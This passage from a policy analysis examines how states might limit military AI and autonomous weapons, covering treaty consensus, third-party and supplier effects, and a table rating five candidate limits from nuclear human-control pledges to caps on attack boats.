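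The consensus rule favours shallow agreements, because the final text can go no further than the most reluctant state will accept. Willing states could instead write their own treaty, as others did when they banned landmines in 1997. They would have plenty of support. The International Committee of the Red Cross points out that in October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

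But the number of states that support a limit is a poor guide to whether it will work. CNAS quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues that a ban can hardly be called successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. A treaty without those states might still stigmatize autonomous weapons, which seems to have been part of the purpose of the landmine ban. But it would not give American and Chinese commanders more time to respond to each other's swarms.

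The Red Cross wants a simpler rule than a general demand for human control. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and restrict the rest. A ban on weapons that target people gives soldiers a clearer line, though they would have to distinguish a crewed vehicle from its crew. It also leaves room for anti-missile air defences, which militaries would be most reluctant to give up.

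Activists say that drones able to choose their own targets have appeared in some conflicts, but their use is not yet widespread. If CNAS is right that limits are easier to agree on before forces depend on a weapon, two more years of talks may make states less likely to accept limits, even if the talks produce a good text.

### Could third states or suppliers undo a deal?

Even if the United States and China agreed on a limit, others could make it worthless. How much this matters depends on the harm the two countries want to reduce.

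Suppose each of the nine nuclear-armed states has a 1 percent chance per year of starting a war by accident through an automated warning system. The combined risk is about 8.6 percent per year. If two of them keep people in charge and so eliminate their own risk, the total falls to 6.8 percent, even if the other seven change nothing. Other states could still add to the danger, but they could not undo the benefit of removing these two risks.

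A limit on weapons that win battles is much more vulnerable to rivals outside the agreement. In the earlier example, two rivals that each cut back by one unit of adoption lost only 2 apiece, because neither fell behind the other. If the United States also competes with Russia, and loses 3 by falling one unit behind it, the same agreement with China leaves the United States worse off by 5 in total. China might have similar worries about India. The United States and China would then need either a third country to join or a limit that gave up so little that falling slightly behind others did not matter.

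Egel and Vaynman recommend broad agreements when a threat could come from anywhere and compliance is easy, and narrow ones when a state mainly wants to restrain one rival. They think three-way talks among the United States, Russia and China are worth exploring, but warn that terms acceptable to two of them may be unacceptable to the third. By these criteria, human control of nuclear weapons suits a broad agreement, while a hotline or a limit on the number of attack boats near Taiwan suits a bilateral one.

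Egel and Vaynman also suggest that the two sides could give up different things. For example, China could accept fewer autonomous boats in exchange for an American limit on missile defence. Such trades might help when one side is ahead, since equal cuts would preserve its lead. But different concessions are harder to compare, and each government would have to persuade its public that it had not given away too much.

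The UN human rights office warns that armed groups and criminal organisations could acquire autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. A cap on how many of these weapons two governments may hold would not prevent this, and could make it more likely if a state kept to the cap at home but sold its surplus abroad. An agreement on numbers would therefore probably need a rule on exports too.

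Suppliers can help enforce a limit if only a few of them make something essential. In 2020 the United States was able to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan because the factories there used American equipment. CNAS suggests that states might use similar bottlenecks to control hardware for military AI. But a country cut off from a supplier has a strong reason to build its own factories, and the method would do little about military uses that run on chips a country already owns.

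A company can also refuse to let its models be used for certain work. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic shows that this achieves little if competitors are willing to take over. After breaking with the company over its limits on the use of Claude, the department moved most of its classified AI work to competitors within months. The limits caused the military some delay and expense but did not bind it.

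AI companies face much the same choice as rival states. A supplier that holds back alone loses the contract to one that does not, although both might prefer a rule that applied to everyone. A government could impose that rule through law or procurement contracts. Trump's June order against interference by suppliers moved in the opposite direction. Its aim is reasonable, but it means China could not count on American companies to enforce an American promise.

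### Five candidate limits

The table below rates five limits that states have discussed or could plausibly negotiate. "Time to respond" is the time a state would have between noticing a violation and suffering serious harm from it. The ratings are judgements, and they assume rivals of roughly equal strength.

| Limit | Shared harm reduced | Gain from cheating | Ease of detection | Time to respond |
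|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Very large but unlikely: accidental nuclear war | Small with a secure second strike, larger without one | Very hard | Possibly years in peacetime, minutes in a crisis |
| No automated attacks on nuclear command | Very large but unlikely: an accident that looks like a first strike | Small, because a person could still order the attack | Hard, since an intrusion does not show who or what started it | Minutes to hours |
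| Incident hotline | Moderate: accidents that the rival misreads | Small, mostly from lying about a real attack | Easy for an unanswered call, hard for a lie | Minutes |
| Common testing standards | Moderate, since much of the harm is private | Moderate: earlier use of new systems | Hard without access to test records | Months for new weapons, less for software updates |
| Cap on autonomous weapons | Moderate to large: swarms and pressure to act faster | Large | Fair for large vehicles if the cap ignores software, poor for small drones | Months or years for hardware, hours for a software change |

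Compliance with the nuclear pledge and the ban on automated attacks is almost impossible to check, so these limits are most likely to hold between states that gain little by breaking them: the United States, Russia and, increasingly, China. Helping a weaker nuclear power protect its forces from a first strike would probably do more to keep it within the limits than stricter wording would.

The ban on automated attacks needs more preparation than the pledge. States would have to agree on which networks count as nuclear command, which is awkward because some systems carry both nuclear and conventional orders, and a government might not want to tell its rival which ones do. A rule against any autonomous attack on the other side's military networks would need no such list, but states would have to give up a good deal more.

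A hotline is cheap, and the two governments seem more likely to use it badly than to cheat on it. They could practise with test messages and measure how quickly each side replies. They could also copy the joint commissions that American and Soviet negotiators created from 1972 onwards, which met regularly to deal with suspected violations. These let each side ask about something odd before treating it as a breach.

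States could keep to testing standards more easily if they agreed on the method and kept the results secret. Governments could exchange their testing procedures, as the A Coruña document suggests, and show one another that an independent office has to approve each weapon, though this would not prove that the office had done its job. Such a standard would help most where both sides already want better testing but fear that it will slow them down. Hegseth's plan to put new commercial models into use within 30 days leaves little time for such testing, so the standard would restrict the United States more than it might seem to.

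A cap offers the most protection against competition in speed, but also gives the largest reward for cheating. CNAS suggests counting all armed drones of a given type, whatever software they run, as Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile because nobody could easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. This would make large vehicles easier to count, but it would also ban some that people steer by remote control. Small drones would still be hard to count.

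The first SALT agreement was easy to accept because it froze launchers near their existing numbers. A freeze on autonomous weapons would be much harder to accept because the Pentagon plans to mass-produce them. Negotiators could start with a high limit on one kind of large vehicle in one area, such as attack boats in a strait. Rivals could monitor compliance with the limit by satellite, but they would have to accept that the software on the permitted boats could change overnight.
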